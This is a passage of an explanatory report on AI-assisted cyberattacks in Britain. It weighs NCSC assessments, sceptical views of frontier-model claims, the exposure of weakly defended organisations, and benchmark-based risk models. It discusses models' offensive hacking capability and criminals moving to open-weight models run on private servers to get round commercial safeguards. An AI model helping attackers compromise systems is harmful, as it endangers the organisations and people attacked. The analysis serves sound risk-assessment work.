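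The number of reports rose only slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden wave of AI attacks in Britain before September 2026. It is weak evidence about the newest models, because the year covered ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Many victims also never report an attack, and some never notice one.

### The NCSC's assessment

The NCSC doesn't regard the lack of a clear rise as reassuring. After the Zero Energy result, the agency's Peter Haigh said the world of cyber had "fundamentally changed compared to a year ago", according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). But Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

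techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary of the NCSC's annual review, reports that none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* adds that the NCSC expects AI mainly to improve and scale up existing techniques rather than find new vulnerabilities.

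These statements are compatible because Zero Energy tested what models can do and the annual review describes what attackers have done with them. Attackers often have little need for novel methods. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Zero Energy is weak evidence about these first steps because it had no real users to deceive and the router error let the models bypass the outer machines.

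ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes Horne's warning of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as attackers exploit old weaknesses on a larger scale. The NCSC also thinks it likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The near-term forecast can be checked against future incident counts, provided that the NCSC keeps its definitions fixed.

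Its advice reflects the same expectation. It recommends that organisations fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Most of its other recommendations, such as taking old systems offline and keeping tested backups, would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

### The view that the claims are overstated

Sceptics of Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and that releasing GPT-5.5 caused no cyber catastrophe. The first point partly reflects the confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but not against the measured improvement in skill, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, attackers need time to adopt new tools, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months.

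Another objection is that older or smaller models could already do much of the work. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence if the models were given only short extracts of code, because recognising a flaw in an extract is far easier than finding it in a whole program. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. That could still have a large practical effect, since people would spend less time checking its reports.

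Uren accepts that the newest models are powerful but thinks the debate about them matters little, because open-weight models are already good enough for ordinary hacking. He believes the person who hacked the 14 companies could have achieved the same automation with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a user's own hardware. Nobody appears to have tested this. An analyst told Axios that hackers still tend to prefer Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require more expertise and computing power, but Flashpoint sees more criminals moving AI tools onto private servers. The disagreement matters for policy because safeguards on commercial models can stop only the people who use those models.

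### Weakly defended organisations

National totals can also hide a change in who gets attacked. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI will hit "trailing-edge organizations" hardest. These are the many organizations that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install updates slowly. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

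Most such organisations have so far escaped serious attacks. Murphy and Stone's explanation is that skilled attackers are scarce and choose the most rewarding targets. In a simple version of their argument, an attack is worthwhile if

chance of payment × size of payment > cost of the attack

A lower cost makes smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose one in 20 purchases of access leads to a ransom and access is the only cost. At Flashpoint's old price, the attacker would need a ransom of about $28,500 to break even. At the new price, about $8,800 would be enough. Many small firms could pay the lower amount but not the higher one.

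Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax fixed a publicly known flaw in most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and took records on about 148 million people. If AI lets attackers build exploits within hours of an announcement, even firms that patch within two weeks will be exposed. Public or working exploit code already existed for 4,015 of the 21,667 vulnerabilities that Flashpoint recorded in the first half of 2026.

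One counterargument is that attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. They cite the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, whose alleged perpetrators said they had not intended to cause fuel shortages. Another objection is that small firms benefit when large technology companies secure the products they sell. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection spreads this way, but many firms depend on custom software that no large supplier maintains.

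The 14-company case fits their prediction that people with little skill will attack more targets, but fits less well with their prediction that AI will make attackers harder to identify, since the attacker left his name on the server. The NCSC also expects organisations with old technology and few resources to become more attractive targets, according to techUK. But the central claim is about which organisations become victims, and neither Flashpoint's total nor the NCSC's shows whether victims are becoming smaller or less well defended. Counts of victims by company size and quality of security would test this directly.

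### Turning scores into attack probabilities

Quantitative risk models try to connect benchmark scores with real harm. The expert estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the safety organisation SaferAI, start from an AI model's score on Cybench or BountyBench. In simplified form, such a risk model calculates

expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

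Estimating expected harm as the product of four factors makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute them one at a time. It also shows that AI could increase harm by attracting more attackers, even if each attack remained just as likely to fail. But multiplying the factors compounds their uncertainty. If AI raises each factor by 20%, expected harm roughly doubles, and if it raises each by 50%, expected harm grows to about five times its original level. Even for a single factor, an expert would struggle to be sure which percentage was closer to the truth.

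The weakest step is inferring a real attack's chance of success from a benchmark score. A model that solves 80% of Cybench's puzzles won't succeed in 80% of attacks, and nobody has a large dataset that pairs models' scores with the results of real attacks. Experts therefore have to use their judgment to estimate how the two are related. Consulting more experts would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of errors they share.

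Existing records can't replace that judgment because they rarely include failed attacks. A count of 100 ransomware victims could mean a 5% success rate from 2,000 attempts or a 1% success rate from 10,000. The study of Anthropic's banned accounts has the opposite problem because it describes many attempts but usually not whether they succeeded.

Cybench can also become saturated. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a risk model based on Cybench would predict almost no further increase in harm, however much better the models became. Researchers could switch to a harder benchmark, but they would need new estimates of what its scores mean for real attacks.

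Defenders and attackers also respond to each other. If cheaper attacks lead companies to patch faster, the chance of success falls as the number of attempts rises, so a calculation that treats the two as independent would overestimate the harm. Checking forecasts against later incidents would reveal such errors, but only if the records included failed attempts and noted whether the attackers had used AI.
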